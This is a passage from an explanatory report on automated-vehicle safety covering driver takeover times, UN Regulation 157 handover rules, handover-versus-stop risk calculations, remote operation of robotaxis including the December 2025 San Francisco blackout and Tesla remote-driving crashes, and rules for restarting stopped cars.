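4. decide whether to brake or change lanes;
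5. act, by steering or pressing a pedal;
6. stabilise the car and carry on driving.

These stages overlap, and a driver can reach a late one without completing the earlier ones. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, cites two studies in which the time people took to get physically ready hardly varied between situations. This may be because grabbing the wheel is partly a reflex. A driver can therefore be holding the wheel before knowing what is wrong.

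The review defines takeover time as the interval from the request to the driver's first deliberate input. Researchers usually count an input once the steering wheel turns more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves more than 10%. Others end the interval when the driver touches the wheel or presses a button, so the figures are hard to compare across studies. None of these definitions includes the sixth stage.

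That stage can take longer than the first five together. Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, in *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, cite a study in which drivers needed at least 15 seconds before they watched the road ahead as much as they do in ordinary driving. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* describes an experiment by Gruden and colleagues in which some drivers pressed the brake but could do nothing else to prevent a collision. Judged by takeover time alone, those drivers could appear to have taken over quickly and successfully.

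### Why a fast takeover can be a bad one

Takeover quality is how well the person drives after taking over, for example how hard they brake, how far they stray from the lane and how close they come to a collision. Time pressure can make a takeover faster but worse. In an experiment by Wu and colleagues, listed in the Delft review, drivers had 3, 7, 11 or 15 seconds to take over, and their mean takeover times were 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 seconds. The researchers recommended the 15-second budget, although drivers took over fastest when they had 3 seconds.

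A designer who chooses between two warning sounds by takeover time alone might pick the one that startles people into swerving. Researchers have not agreed on a measure of takeover quality to use instead. Liang and colleagues found 38 indicators in the literature and warn that studies using different indicators can reach opposite conclusions. For a fallback, the most useful measure is probably the one in the safety requirement, such as whether the car hit anything or left its lane.

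### Measured takeover times

The University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) describes an experiment by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton. They had 26 people aged 20 to 52 drive at 70 mph on a simulated motorway, with and without a distracting task. Every 30 to 45 seconds, the system prompted them to take control or give it back. In these non-emergency conditions, people took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control. Eriksson and Stanton advise designers to plan for this whole range instead of the average.

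*Transition to Manual* (Eriksson, Banks and Stanton, 2017) compared simulator results with driving on real motorways. Its 26 simulator drivers appear to be the same people as before, so their range of 1.97 to 25.75 seconds is not an independent finding. Their median takeover time was 4.56 seconds. Another 12 people drove a Tesla on two English motorways and had a median of 3.08 seconds, with a range of 1.21 to 15.41.

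The road drivers may have been faster because they were in real danger, but the two groups also differed in other ways. The road drivers had taken extra driver training and knew similar assistance systems. They could take over with the brake, the steering wheel or a stalk beside it, whereas the simulator drivers had to find a button on a touch screen. A safety driver sat next to the road drivers, and the researchers reminded them that they were responsible for the car. They had to keep paying attention to the road, which a Level 3 driver may not have to do.

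Eriksson and colleagues conclude that simulators show the right pattern even if the times are too long, citing a correlation of 0.97 between simulator and road times. But they sorted each set from shortest to longest before correlating them, and two sorted lists always rise together. The correlation shows that the two distributions have a similar shape, but not that someone who is slow in a simulator is also slow on the road.

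Professional test drivers respond faster still. Liang and colleagues cite records of 1,143 takeovers from four companies testing automated cars in California, where the companies' mean times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. These drivers are paid to watch the road, so their times are poor predictors of how quickly a commuter will respond. The review also cites a larger literature survey by Zhang and colleagues, in which the studies' mean times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds.

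All these distributions have a long tail of slow responses, which a designer can easily underestimate. In the Southampton simulator, the median takeover time was 4.56 seconds, and the middle half of the times spanned only 1.63 seconds. If we fit a lognormal curve, a common choice for reaction times, to these two figures, it predicts that about one takeover in 700 will last longer than 10 seconds and practically none longer than 20. Yet one driver took 25.75 seconds in an experiment with roughly 300 takeovers. The slowest responses probably have different causes, such as a driver missing the request or wanting to finish a task first, and a curve fitted to typical responses doesn't account for these.

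### Distraction

Distracted drivers need longer to take over, and how much longer depends on the distraction. The Southampton drivers took longer when they had a second task. In a simulator experiment by Körber and colleagues, cited in the Delft review, younger drivers with no other task took over in 2.58 seconds on average in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. A phone conversation added less than 0.4 seconds at any traffic density, so traffic mattered more than the conversation.

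Drivers seem to respond more slowly to a takeover request when they are holding a phone. According to Bazilinskyy and colleagues, Zhang's survey found shorter response times when people weren't holding a device, when the situation was urgent, and when the request combined a visual signal with sound or vibration. It found no consistent effect of age. A car can switch off a film on its own screen when it issues a request, but it can't switch off the driver's phone.

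Bazilinskyy and colleagues also studied how people behave while they wait for a request to take over. In November 2024, they drove eight Dutch driving assessors, who train examiners, through real traffic jams in a car that seemed to drive itself but had a hidden professional driver. The assessors sat in the back behind a dummy steering wheel, watched the road on a screen and responded to requests by pressing two buttons. Although they were allowed to look away, they mostly kept watching the traffic and tried to predict when they would have to take over.

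This is weak evidence that ordinary drivers would stay alert. The assessors were experts, the rides were short, and the researchers asked them to say aloud what they saw and thought, which is hard to do without paying attention. The study is more useful as a description of what a careful driver does. For instance, the assessors wanted to know why they had to take over, which a warning sound alone doesn't explain.

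### Failures with little or no warning

The system can request a takeover only if it detects that it needs help. If the position reading is wrong and the software has not detected the error, the system sends no request and the time budget is zero.

Drivers respond more slowly when automation suddenly fails than they do to sudden events in ordinary driving, even when they are supposed to be watching. Eriksson and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of many experiments, in which people driving by hand took about one second to respond to a sudden event. People using adaptive cruise control or assisted steering took 1.1 to 1.5 seconds longer when the automation suddenly failed. At 130 km/h, the car travels another 40 to 54 m in that extra time.

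Even when the system warns the driver, the warning can come too late. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports tests of two real vehicles in situations that made them drift out of their lane. On average, one requested a takeover 0.56 seconds before leaving the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. A driver with the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds would respond more than two seconds after the car had crossed the line. A log would still show the takeover request, so an investigator could wrongly blame the driver for responding too late.

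### Takeovers recorded on real roads

*ADAS-TO* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects 15,659 recordings in which a driver-assistance system switched off and the driver resumed control. The recordings come from 327 drivers and 22 makes of car. Each lasts 20 seconds and combines video of the road with data on speed, steering and pedals. These are Level 2 systems, so the drivers should have been watching the road. The drivers usually switched the system off themselves, so most recordings contain no takeover request and can't be used to measure how drivers respond to one.

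Dangerous takeovers were rare in the recordings. Drivers often took over for ordinary reasons, such as a turn or a traffic light. Where radar was tracking a slower vehicle ahead, the median time to a collision at unchanged speeds was 14.9 seconds. Only 285 recordings, or 1.8%, met the researchers' definition of critical, which was less than 3 seconds from a collision or less than 0.8 seconds behind the vehicle in front. In 172 of these 285, the car's acceleration or braking changed abruptly, a sign that drivers struggled to control the car smoothly. The definition covers only the vehicle ahead, so a car drifting off the road would not count as critical.

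In 13.7% of all recordings, the driver gave no steering or pedal input from 0.2 seconds before the assistance switched off until 0.5 seconds after. Some of these cases were probably harmless, for example at very low speed. At motorway speed, a car travels about 18 m in half a second with no one in control.

Wang and colleagues then had an AI model examine video frames from 5, 3 and 1 seconds before each critical takeover. In 59.3% of the critical cases, it found visible signs of the hazard at least 3 seconds in advance. This suggests that software could often warn earlier than a system based on distance and speed alone. But the researchers chose these cases because they had turned out to be dangerous, and they gave the model the distance and speed measurements too. The same signs may appear on many uneventful drives, so designers can't use the figure to estimate how many false alarms such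 a warning would cause.

The data also covers only events in which the assistance switched off, so it leaves out cases where the assistance stayed on and the driver should have taken over but didn't. Ten drivers contributed 40.4% of the recordings, and a model trained on all the recordings could learn those drivers' habits.

### Choosing the time budget

Researchers have often used a time budget of 7 seconds. Liang and colleagues list studies that recommend between 5 and 15 seconds, and they argue that no fixed budget can suit every driver and situation. They propose an adaptive one:

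time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

The software predicts the takeover time from the traffic, the driver's posture and gaze, and similar information. It then adds a buffer, which gives the driver time to do something useful after taking over and allows for errors in the prediction. For a driver whose hands are near the wheel, the prediction might be 3 seconds. With a buffer of 4 seconds, the request has to come 7 seconds before the driver must be in control. For someone holding a laptop, the prediction might be 9 seconds and the total 13.

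In one experiment that the review cites, Li and colleagues compared buffers of 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds and found that 4 was the shortest that kept collisions below their chosen limit. Liang and colleagues also subtracted typical takeover times from the budgets recommended in ten studies, which left an average buffer of 6 seconds. That average reflects the budgets researchers tried more than the time drivers need. In eight of the ten studies, the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one tested, so the experiments couldn't show where extra time stops helping.

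Too long a budget can also cause problems, because drivers may take an early request for a false alarm and ignore it if the hazard isn't visible yet. The review suggests that results improve as the budget grows and then get worse, but it gives no number for the turning point. Older participants in one study preferred a 45-second budget to a 15-second one, which suggests that the turning point varies a lot between people.

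Takeover time is also hard to predict because it depends on the budget. In Wu's experiment, people took almost a second longer to take over when they had 7 seconds than when they had 3. If the software bases its prediction on experiments with short budgets and then offers a long budget, drivers will tend to respond later than predicted. The software should therefore use the budget it is about to offer as an input to its prediction.

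*Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, 2026), a doctoral thesis based on simulator experiments, limits its method to takeovers that the car can foresee, such as at the end of a motorway or before a stretch of bad weather. If the vehicle in front brakes suddenly, the thesis leaves the response to an automatic fallback. The same division makes sense for shields. A shield should request a takeover when it predicts that it will run out of permitted actions. If it has already run out, it should use another fallback first.

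### The rule for automated lane keeping

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out how one kind of Level 3 system, automated lane keeping, must hand over control. It covers the system's use on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. The United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties to the regulation.

The original version, in force since January 2021, limited these systems to 60 km/h. Amendments that took effect on 4 January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h, and the description below follows the amended version. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, lists a fourth supplement to these amendments as adopted, so a manufacturer needs to check the current text before relying on the numbers here.

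The table shows what happens if nobody responds to a request, and how far a car travels if it stays at 130 km/h until it has to stop.

| Time after the request | What the car does | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Issues the request and keeps driving | 0 m |
| 4 s at the latest | Makes the request more insistent | 144 m |
| 10 s at the earliest | Begins the minimal risk manoeuvre | 361 m |
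| About 19 s | Comes to a standstill after braking at 4 m/s² | 524 m |

The car may slow down during the first 10 seconds but normally must not stop. In the minimal risk manoeuvre, it is meant to brake no harder than 4 m/s², so if the person never responds, it travels at least roughly 524 m before stopping. It must choose the stopping place that most reduces risk under the circumstances, changing lanes to get there if it can. Bazilinskyy and colleagues note that only cars that can make these lane changes may use the higher speed limit.

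The 10 seconds are a minimum wait before the manoeuvre, and the hazard may be less than 10 seconds away. The regulation distinguishes between planned and unplanned events. For a planned event, such as a motorway exit the driver has to take, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before the exit if nobody responds. In our example, that means at least 524 m before the exit. This is the same idea as a recoverable state, because the car waits for the driver only as long as its own backup can still succeed.

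For an unplanned event, such as a load falling from a lorry, the car issues the request as soon as it detects the problem. If the load is 200 m ahead, the car reaches it in 5.5 seconds at 130 km/h, before the 10 seconds are over, so the car must deal with the load itself. Braking at 5 m/s² takes 130 m, so the car can stop in time if it starts braking within 1.9 seconds. A driver who took over after 3.08 seconds, the median in the English motorway test, and then braked equally hard would need about 242 m to stop.

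If an essential part of the car or its software fails, the minimal risk manoeuvre may begin immediately. The car must still try to let the driver take over safely.

The regulation also requires the car to check that the driver is available. The car must ask the driver to take over if they leave the seat for more than a second or unbuckle the belt. It must also treat the driver as unavailable unless it has detected at least two separate signs of availability, such as blinking and a deliberate head movement, in the past 30 seconds. These checks can detect an empty seat or a sleeping driver, but they can't determine whether a driver who is awake is aware of the surrounding traffic.

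After the minimal risk manoeuvre, the system switches off. The car must not move again without manual input, and the driver can reactivate the system only after restarting the engine.

Some manufacturers have recently paused their Level 3 systems. Bazilinskyy and colleagues report that the manufacturers blame low demand, expensive hardware and the few conditions in which the systems work. A driver who has to take over for every tunnel, roadworks and downpour has little time for anything else.

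### When a handover is safer than a stop

A designer can compare a handover with a stop using three probabilities of serious harm. Let r_stop be the probability if the car simply stops, r_human the probability if a person takes over in time, and r_late the probability if the person takes over too late or not at all. If p is the chance that the person is late, the handover has a total risk of

(1 − p) × r_human + p × r_late

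This is lower than r_stop only if

p < (r_stop − r_human) / (r_late − r_human)

provided that a timely takeover is safer than stopping and a late one is more dangerous. If r_stop is 0.02, r_human is 0.01 and r_late is 0.30, the limit is 0.01 / 0.29, or about 3.4%. The handover is then safer only if at least 96.6% of drivers respond in time, even though a timely takeover halves the risk.

These values are invented, and the result depends strongly on them. If stopping is more dangerous, say 0.05 because the car would block a fast lane at night, the limit rises to about 14%. If a timely takeover carries the same risk as a stop, the limit is 0 and there is no reason to request one. r_human has to account for drivers who respond in time but do the wrong thing, so a designer who assumes that every timely takeover is good will set the limit too high.

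Showing that p is low enough takes many trials. We can be 95% confident that p is below 3.4% only after about 86 independent trials with no late driver. With 12 drivers, as in the motorway test, p could still be as high as 22% even if none of them were late. Repeating the test with the same 12 people wouldn't solve this, because a driver who is alert in one trial will probably be alert in the next.

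The designer also has to estimate p for the situations in which the car will make requests. A driver who responds quickly on an empty motorway in the afternoon may be asleep at 2 a.m. The car can use different limits for different situations, or use its driver monitoring to decide whether asking is worthwhile. If the driver's eyes have been closed for 20 seconds, p is close to 1, and the car should prepare to stop while it tries to wake the driver.

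### Starting a safe manoeuvre while asking

The high value of r_late applies to a car that depends on the driver once the time budget has run out. A late driver is much less dangerous if the car starts slowing down when it issues the request and comes to a stop if nobody responds.

Slowing down adds a small risk, because someone may hit the car from behind. Suppose it raises the risk when the driver takes over in time from 0.01 to 0.012, and the risk when the driver responds too late is now 0.025, slightly more than the 0.02 for an immediate stop. The limit on p becomes (0.02 − 0.012) / (0.025 − 0.012), or about 62%, so asking the driver is now worthwhile even if more than half of all drivers respond too late.

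The comparison for a single request looks like this:

| Chance that the driver is late | Stop without asking | Ask and depend on the driver | Ask while slowing down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.012 |
| 3.4% | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.012 |
| 10% | 0.020 | 0.039 | 0.013 |
| 70% | 0.020 | 0.213 | 0.021 |

With these numbers, depending on the driver is best only when the chance of the driver being late is below about 0.7%. Between 0.7% and 62%, slowing down while asking the driver to take over is best, and above 62% the car should just stop.

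The automated lane-keeping rule lies between these options. In ordinary cases the car keeps driving for 10 seconds before it begins to stop, which avoids needless braking if the driver responds. This is acceptable only if the car can still drive safely for those 10 seconds. If it has lost its view of the road, driving another 361 m at full speed could easily be worse than braking at once.

*Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites two groups of researchers who found that drivers were sometimes almost unable to stabilise the car after taking over. They recommend that in such cases the car stop automatically, without asking the driver to take over. In the formula, these are cases where even a timely takeover is at least as dangerous as a stop.

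Combining the request with a manoeuvre risks the driver taking over halfway through. If the car begins braking at 4 m/s² after 10 seconds and the driver responds two seconds later, the car is doing about 101 km/h with its hazard lights on, and the traffic behind is catching up. The car may also be partway into another lane. A driver who presses the accelerator out of habit, or takes hold of the wheel without steering, could interrupt a manoeuvre that was going well.

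The designer therefore has to specify which inputs end the manoeuvre. The car could keep braking until the driver makes a clear and sustained input, with the display always showing whether the car or the driver is in control. But the driver may have seen something that the car has missed, so a firm turn of the wheel or a hard press on the brake should take effect immediately. Experiments should test takeovers during the manoeuvre, since taking over a steadily moving car is easier.

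## Using remote operators and restarting after a stop

A robotaxi may have nobody on board who can take over, so the company running it connects it to a remote operator. Like a driver who has just looked up from a phone, the operator has to understand an unfamiliar scene before acting, but sees it only through the car's cameras.

### Answering, approving and driving

Suppose a robotaxi stops behind a lorry in a narrow street because its software can't tell whether the lorry is parked. A remote operator can answer that question and let the car plan its own way past, approve a path the car proposes across the centre line, or take over the steering, accelerator and brakes.

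| Form of help | What the operator does | What the connection must carry | If the connection fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering a question | Looks at the scene and picks an answer | A few pictures and a short reply | The car goes on waiting |
| Approving a plan | Compares a proposed path with the scene | Pictures, the path, and a reply that is still valid when it arrives | The car goes on waiting, or finishes or abandons the path by itself |
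| Driving | Controls speed and steering continuously | Live video one way and commands the other, with very little delay | A moving car has no driver |

The standard SAE J3016, as quoted in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026), has two terms for what a remote operator does. In remote assistance, the operator gives information or advice to a car that still drives itself. In remote driving, the operator controls the brakes, steering and accelerator in real time.

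Delay matters much more in remote driving. If video takes 0.2 s to reach the operator and a command takes 0.1 s to return, a car at 50 km/h travels about 4 m in that time, not counting the operator's reaction time. The same delay hardly affects the answer to a question, because the car is standing still or driving itself. But an approval can go out of date. If a cyclist enters the path two seconds after the operator approves it, the car has to detect the cyclist without help. An approval should therefore expire after a few seconds, and the shield should keep checking every action along the approved path.

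Companies and countries give remote operators different amounts of control. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that its remote staff only give recommendations, which the car's software can accept or reject, according to UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*. The company described one exception, a tool that lets a trained employee move a blocked car forward at up to 2 mph with fixed steering angles, and said nobody had used it outside training. Tesla's remote operators do drive its cars. In Germany, the operator checks the manoeuvres that a stopped car proposes and accepts one, or suggests another if the car requests one, according to *Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026).

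An operator who approves plans may stop checking them closely after a hundred good ones in a row. Kröger and Brettin list steady attention during monotonous work among the skills an operator needs, and they expect more errors when a difficult case suddenly follows a long quiet period.

### Remote driving when the link fails

Brettin and colleagues examine a common plan for remote driving. An automated car reaches roadworks that its software isn't designed for and calls a remote operator, who drives it through. The software takes over again at the far end.

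If the connection fails while the operator is helping the car through the roadworks, the car has to fall back on its own software. But it only needed the operator if the software couldn't handle the roadworks, and in that case nothing on board is designed to bring the car to safety there.

Companies mostly decide where to allow remote driving by measuring the mobile network. Brettin and colleagues argue that no measurement can guarantee a connection, because the connection depends on masts that the manufacturer doesn't control and on how many other people are using them. A second network makes a failure less likely but can't rule it out.

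They therefore propose instead that a remote operator may drive only where the car could carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre without the connection, using a system built only for that manoeuvre. In their example, the automated driving software can handle a motorway in dry weather but not in rain, while the system for the minimal risk manoeuvre can handle both. The software drives when it is dry, and a remote operator may take over when it rains. Neither system can handle snow, so the car may not drive there in winter, even with a perfect connection and a skilled operator.

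This is the recoverable-state test again, with a lost link as another disturbance the backup controller has to handle. As with the other disturbances, braking in a straight line may not be enough. In an earlier simulation of a remotely driven car with another car behind it, several of the same researchers found a high probability of a rear-end collision, even when the car braked no harder than a human would. Other researchers have proposed that the operator always keep a clear corridor ahead of the car. At 50 km/h, if the car takes 0.5 s to detect the lost link and then brakes at 4 m/s², the corridor has to be about 31 m long. It prevents a collision with something ahead but doesn't reduce the risk of a rear-end collision.

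The proposal is a concept that has not been built or tested. It acknowledges that a car able to reach safety alone in these conditions is in effect a Level 4 vehicle, one that needs no human as a fallback. Developers often turn to remote driving to avoid having to build one. But the emergency system has an easier task than the full driving software. A car that can't interpret a workman's hand signals may still find an empty space beside the cones and stop there.

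A harder problem is that the car may not detect that it has left the conditions its emergency system was designed for. If rain turns to sleet and no sensor detects the change, the operator keeps driving without knowing that the fallback is gone. Brettin and colleagues class this as an unsafe state, and their proposal offers only better monitoring to prevent it. They would consider deliberately driving outside the permitted conditions only in emergencies, such as rescuing people from a natural disaster.

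### How many operators a fleet needs

Remote help can also fail while every connection works, because too many cars ask at once. The average number of busy operators is

number of vehicles × requests per vehicle per minute × minutes per request

Suppose each robotaxi in a hypothetical fleet of 500 asks for help once every ten minutes, and each request takes an operator 20 seconds. The fleet then makes 50 requests a minute, which keeps an average of 50 × 1/3, or about 17, operators busy. Having only 17 operators would be too few, because requests arrive unevenly and a queue would form whenever several came together. With 25 operators, only about 4% of requests would have to wait, according to the Erlang C formula, which call centres use to plan staffing.

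The formula assumes that the cars request help independently. But an external event can cause many cars to request help at once, just as a shared fault can stop a whole fleet. When the power fails, for example, every car in the district encounters dark traffic lights within a few minutes. Heavy snow or a street festival could have the same effect. Because the cars run the same software, they are also likely to need help in the same situations.

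Suppose such an event makes each car request help five times as often. The fleet now sends 250 requests a minute and needs about 83 operators. The 25 on duty can answer 75 a minute, so the backlog at first grows by about 175 requests a minute. Its growth then slows, because a car that is waiting for an answer sends no further requests. If the surge continues, the number of stationary cars levels off at about 350, with 25 getting help and 325 waiting. Each car waits more than four minutes for an operator, and the help itself takes 20 seconds.

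Stationary cars can make the surge worse because they block other cars, which then ask for help too, and because operators take longer to assess a scene full of stalled traffic. If each request takes 40 seconds instead of 20, about 425 of the 500 cars end up standing still.

A company could keep 83 operators on duty, but most of them would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. Otherwise it has to reduce the number of questions by 70%, to the 75 a minute that 25 people can answer. If an operator confirms that the lights at a junction are out, that answer could be used for every car that reaches it in the next few minutes. The company could also take cars off the road before they get stuck, but in this example more than 100 cars are waiting after the first minute, so an automatic alarm should start the response.

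### The San Francisco outage of 20 December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the local utility's customers in the city, as Fortune (2025) reported. Traffic lights went dark across the affected area, where Waymo was running hundreds of robotaxis.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also sends a remote operator a request to confirm that it may go, and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published a few days after the outage, explains that the company introduced these requests as a precaution when its fleet was much smaller. The requests had worked in smaller power cuts.

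In a fuller account filed with its state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) said that some traffic lights were dark by noon and that its cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 p.m. the number of confirmation requests rose far above normal. Operators took longer to answer, and some cars waited at dark junctions for a reply. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its service and began to park its cars or call them back.

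Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which they couldn't proceed without outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and staff had to collect the car after the rest. Some news reports mistakenly described the stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars, nearly twice the number of cars in the area. Waymo says some of the stops happened in ordinary congestion, not at dark traffic lights.

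*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a response to Waymo's filing, lists 42 reported incidents with automated cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the Saturday before. Most came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service, which keeps new passengers out of the cars but doesn't move cars that are already stuck.

Waymo cars got in the way of the fire department three times. One blocked traffic at the burning substation, and firefighters had to move it before more engines could get in. Another stopped an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. The third blocked a street near an active fire. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times to report problems caused by the backlog, and one of them stayed on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold.

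Waymo and San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, disagree about how often emergency crews had to move cars themselves. Waymo knows of two cases, while SFMTA found at least four in its records and believes there were more that crews had no time to write down.

Some experts initially suggested in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) that the blackout had interrupted the mobile network and cut the cars off from their operators. In its filing, Waymo blames the number of requests instead. The cause affects the remedy, because extra operators can't help a car that has no connection.

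We can't check Waymo's explanation with the queue calculation because the company hasn't published how many requests it received, how long each took or how many operators were working. Waymo said at a hearing in March 2026 that it had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). If all 70 were on duty and each request took 20 seconds, they could answer 210 a minute. That would be enough for 800 cars that each sent one request every four minutes, if no car in another city needed help. A car crossing a district without working traffic lights could easily send requests more often.

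The delay in suspending the service made the backlog worse. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo said at the hearing that it didn't cancel trips at once because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations, and that the utility's estimates of when the power would return had been too optimistic.

Missy Cummings, a robotics professor who has advised the US road safety regulator, called for federal rules on remote operation that include backup staff for catastrophic failures, the Cyprus Mail reported. Koopman warned that an earthquake would have been a much more serious test. Both want extra requirements for companies whose fleets pass a certain size. Waymo also drew criticism for its secrecy. In January it refused to give the regulator the number of stops in public, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).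 It voluntarily disclosed the number three weeks later.

Waymo has since changed its software and procedures. A sudden rise in requests about dark traffic lights now sets off an internal alert, and staff can mark a region as blacked out so that cars there ask less often. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, says the company has also trained its hotline staff further and created a system for deciding which problems to handle first. At the hearing, Waymo wouldn't say how many operators it had added or commit to feeding the city's "avoid the area" messages directly into its software.

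Marking a region as blacked out shortens the queue, but it also removes a check that Waymo once thought necessary. In support of the change, the company notes that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. Even if none of these crossings led to an accident, the true accident rate could be as high as about one in 2,300. Operators had also confirmed some of the crossings, so the total is weaker evidence of how safely the cars cross without confirmation.

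Regulators have moved more slowly. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said after the outage that it was writing rules for remote drivers, and the Public Utilities Commission asked companies about the outage as part of a broader review of its rules. San Francisco wants the commission to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, joint exercises with city agencies, and data on where and how long cars stop. Waymo replied that the outage raised no safety or reliability issue that the review needed to address. The most specific requirement comes from AB 1777, a state law that predates the outage and gave companies until 1 July 2026 to staff a phone line on which first responders can reach a human within 30 seconds.

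### Tesla's crashes under remote driving

US companies have to report crashes of their automated cars to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). For about a year, Tesla was the only one that had the regulator black out every description of what happened, according to Electrek (2026). The descriptions became public in spring 2026. NHTSA's September 2026 release brought the number of crashes in which a remote operator was driving to five, out of 36 reports on Tesla's robotaxis, as UA.News relates:

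| Date and place | What happened under remote control |
|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | The car drove up a kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph |
| January 2026, Austin | The car hit a construction barrier at 9 mph |
| May 2026, Houston | The car hit a tree stump |
| August 2026, Dallas | The car hit a parked SUV at about 0.4 mph while squeezing past a concrete mixer |
| August 2026, Austin | The car hit a dumpster in an alley at about 1 mph |

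The Houston crash appears to be NHTSA file 13781-15395, which Walford (2026) says in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News* was formally classified as a remote operator collision. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that both of the earlier Austin crashes happened with a safety monitor behind the wheel and no passengers. The two August crashes caused only property damage.

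We can't tell from five crashes how risky remote driving is, because Tesla doesn't disclose how often its operators take over. The operators also take over in difficult places, where any driver would be more likely to scrape something, and Tesla wrote the crash descriptions itself.

At 0.4 mph a car moves about 5 cm in 0.3 s, so delayed video can hardly explain the Dallas crash. More likely the operator misjudged the gap, which is easy to do through cameras. A shield could help here if it stayed active while a person was driving, just as Humphrey and colleagues' shield corrects a drone operator's commands. It would then block the last few centimetres of movement unless the operator explicitly overrode it.

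In at least three of the five crashes, the car was stationary before the operator moved it. In the January crash, for example, the safety monitor asked for help with navigation, and the operator took over the stopped car and drove it straight ahead, according to the NHTSA description in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. As in the Cruise crash, the danger came from moving again after a stop.

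### Whether to move a stopped car

Most work on minimal risk manoeuvres ends when the car has stopped. Kröger and Brettin ask what should happen next, and their answer begins with the reason for the stop. They collected 27 reasons in three groups:

- The car can no longer drive normally in conditions it was designed for, for instance after an accident, a sensor fault, a lost radio link or sudden ice.
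- The car has reached the limits of those conditions, or its sensors no longer give reliable information.
- Something happened that the designers had not planned for, such as a passenger interfering or a hazard more severe than they had assumed.

The reason for a stop affects what the car can still do and whether an operator can help it remotely. The operator can wait for a rain shower to pass, but waiting won't fix a steering fault. If the car stopped because its radio link failed, the operator may be unable to reach it, and someone then has to drive out to it.

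The operator can leave the car where it is, send it back into traffic, or have it drive slowly to a better place. Kröger and Brettin compare these options for different stopping places. A car standing in a motorway lane is in serious danger, so the operator has a strong reason to get it moving or at least onto the hard shoulder. But moving a damaged car can make things worse, because it may swerve into the next lane, the link may fail on the way, and drivers used to a stationary car may not expect it to move.

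A car that stopped on the hard shoulder because of heavy rain can drive again once the rain ends, but it would have to accelerate from a standstill into fast traffic. The operator may decide it is safer to leave it there until a recovery vehicle arrives. Speeds are lower in a town, and an operator who finds the car at the side of the road usually has time to arrange a repair. If the car is blocking a lane, the operator should still try to move it.

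Sometimes both staying and moving are too dangerous. Kröger and Brettin conclude that the car perhaps shouldn't have been driving there. If a tunnel has no shoulder and stopping inside it would be unacceptable, the car should enter only if it can be expected to get through even with a fault.

Their evidence is limited. They drew trees of yes-or-no questions for five of the reasons, in two brainstorming sessions with at most eight experts. The trees show which questions an operator has to answer, but not how often each branch occurs or how often operators choose wrongly. The study covers only privately owned cars, not fleets.

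### What the rules require before a restart

According to Kröger and Brettin, EU Regulation 2022/1426 allows a fully automated car to leave its minimal risk condition only after a check has confirmed that the cause of the stop is gone. The car's self-checks, an operator on board or a remote operator may confirm this, alone or together. The international standard ISO 23793-1, published in 2024, always requires a human to interact with the system before the car resumes operation. A car that restarted after only a successful self-check could therefore comply with the EU regulation but violate the ISO standard.

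Neither text specifies how to get the car moving again. The EU leaves the operating instructions to the manufacturer's manual. Kröger and Brettin find no guidance for cases where the cause of the stop is still present and the car has to leave the road. They also find none for a partial fault, such as the loss of a spare power supply, with which the car could still drive for a while. Germany and Switzerland regulate the restart in more detail. In Switzerland, if the car can't drive away by itself, only a driver on the spot may move it.

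The EU condition can also be met when moving is dangerous. Suppose a car stops because of fog, and a child then sits down in front of its bumper. When the fog lifts, the cause of the stop is gone, but the car must not move. In the San Francisco dragging accident, too, the important question was whether anyone was in the way. A restart check should therefore confirm that the cause has gone, that the space around and under the car is clear, and that the car won't meet the same problem again soon after restarting.

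A human check adds less than it seems to if the operator relies only on the car's own sensors. Suppose half of all stopped cars still have the fault that stopped them, and the self-check catches 90% of these and never rejects a healthy car. About 9% of the cars that pass are still faulty. If an operator independently catches 90% of the remaining faults, the figure drops to about 1%. But if a dirty camera misleads both the software and the operator, it stays at 9%. Kröger and Brettin point out that the stopped car is usually the operator's main source of information. A passenger's phone call, a traffic camera or a second car driving past would give the operator information that the fault doesn't affect.

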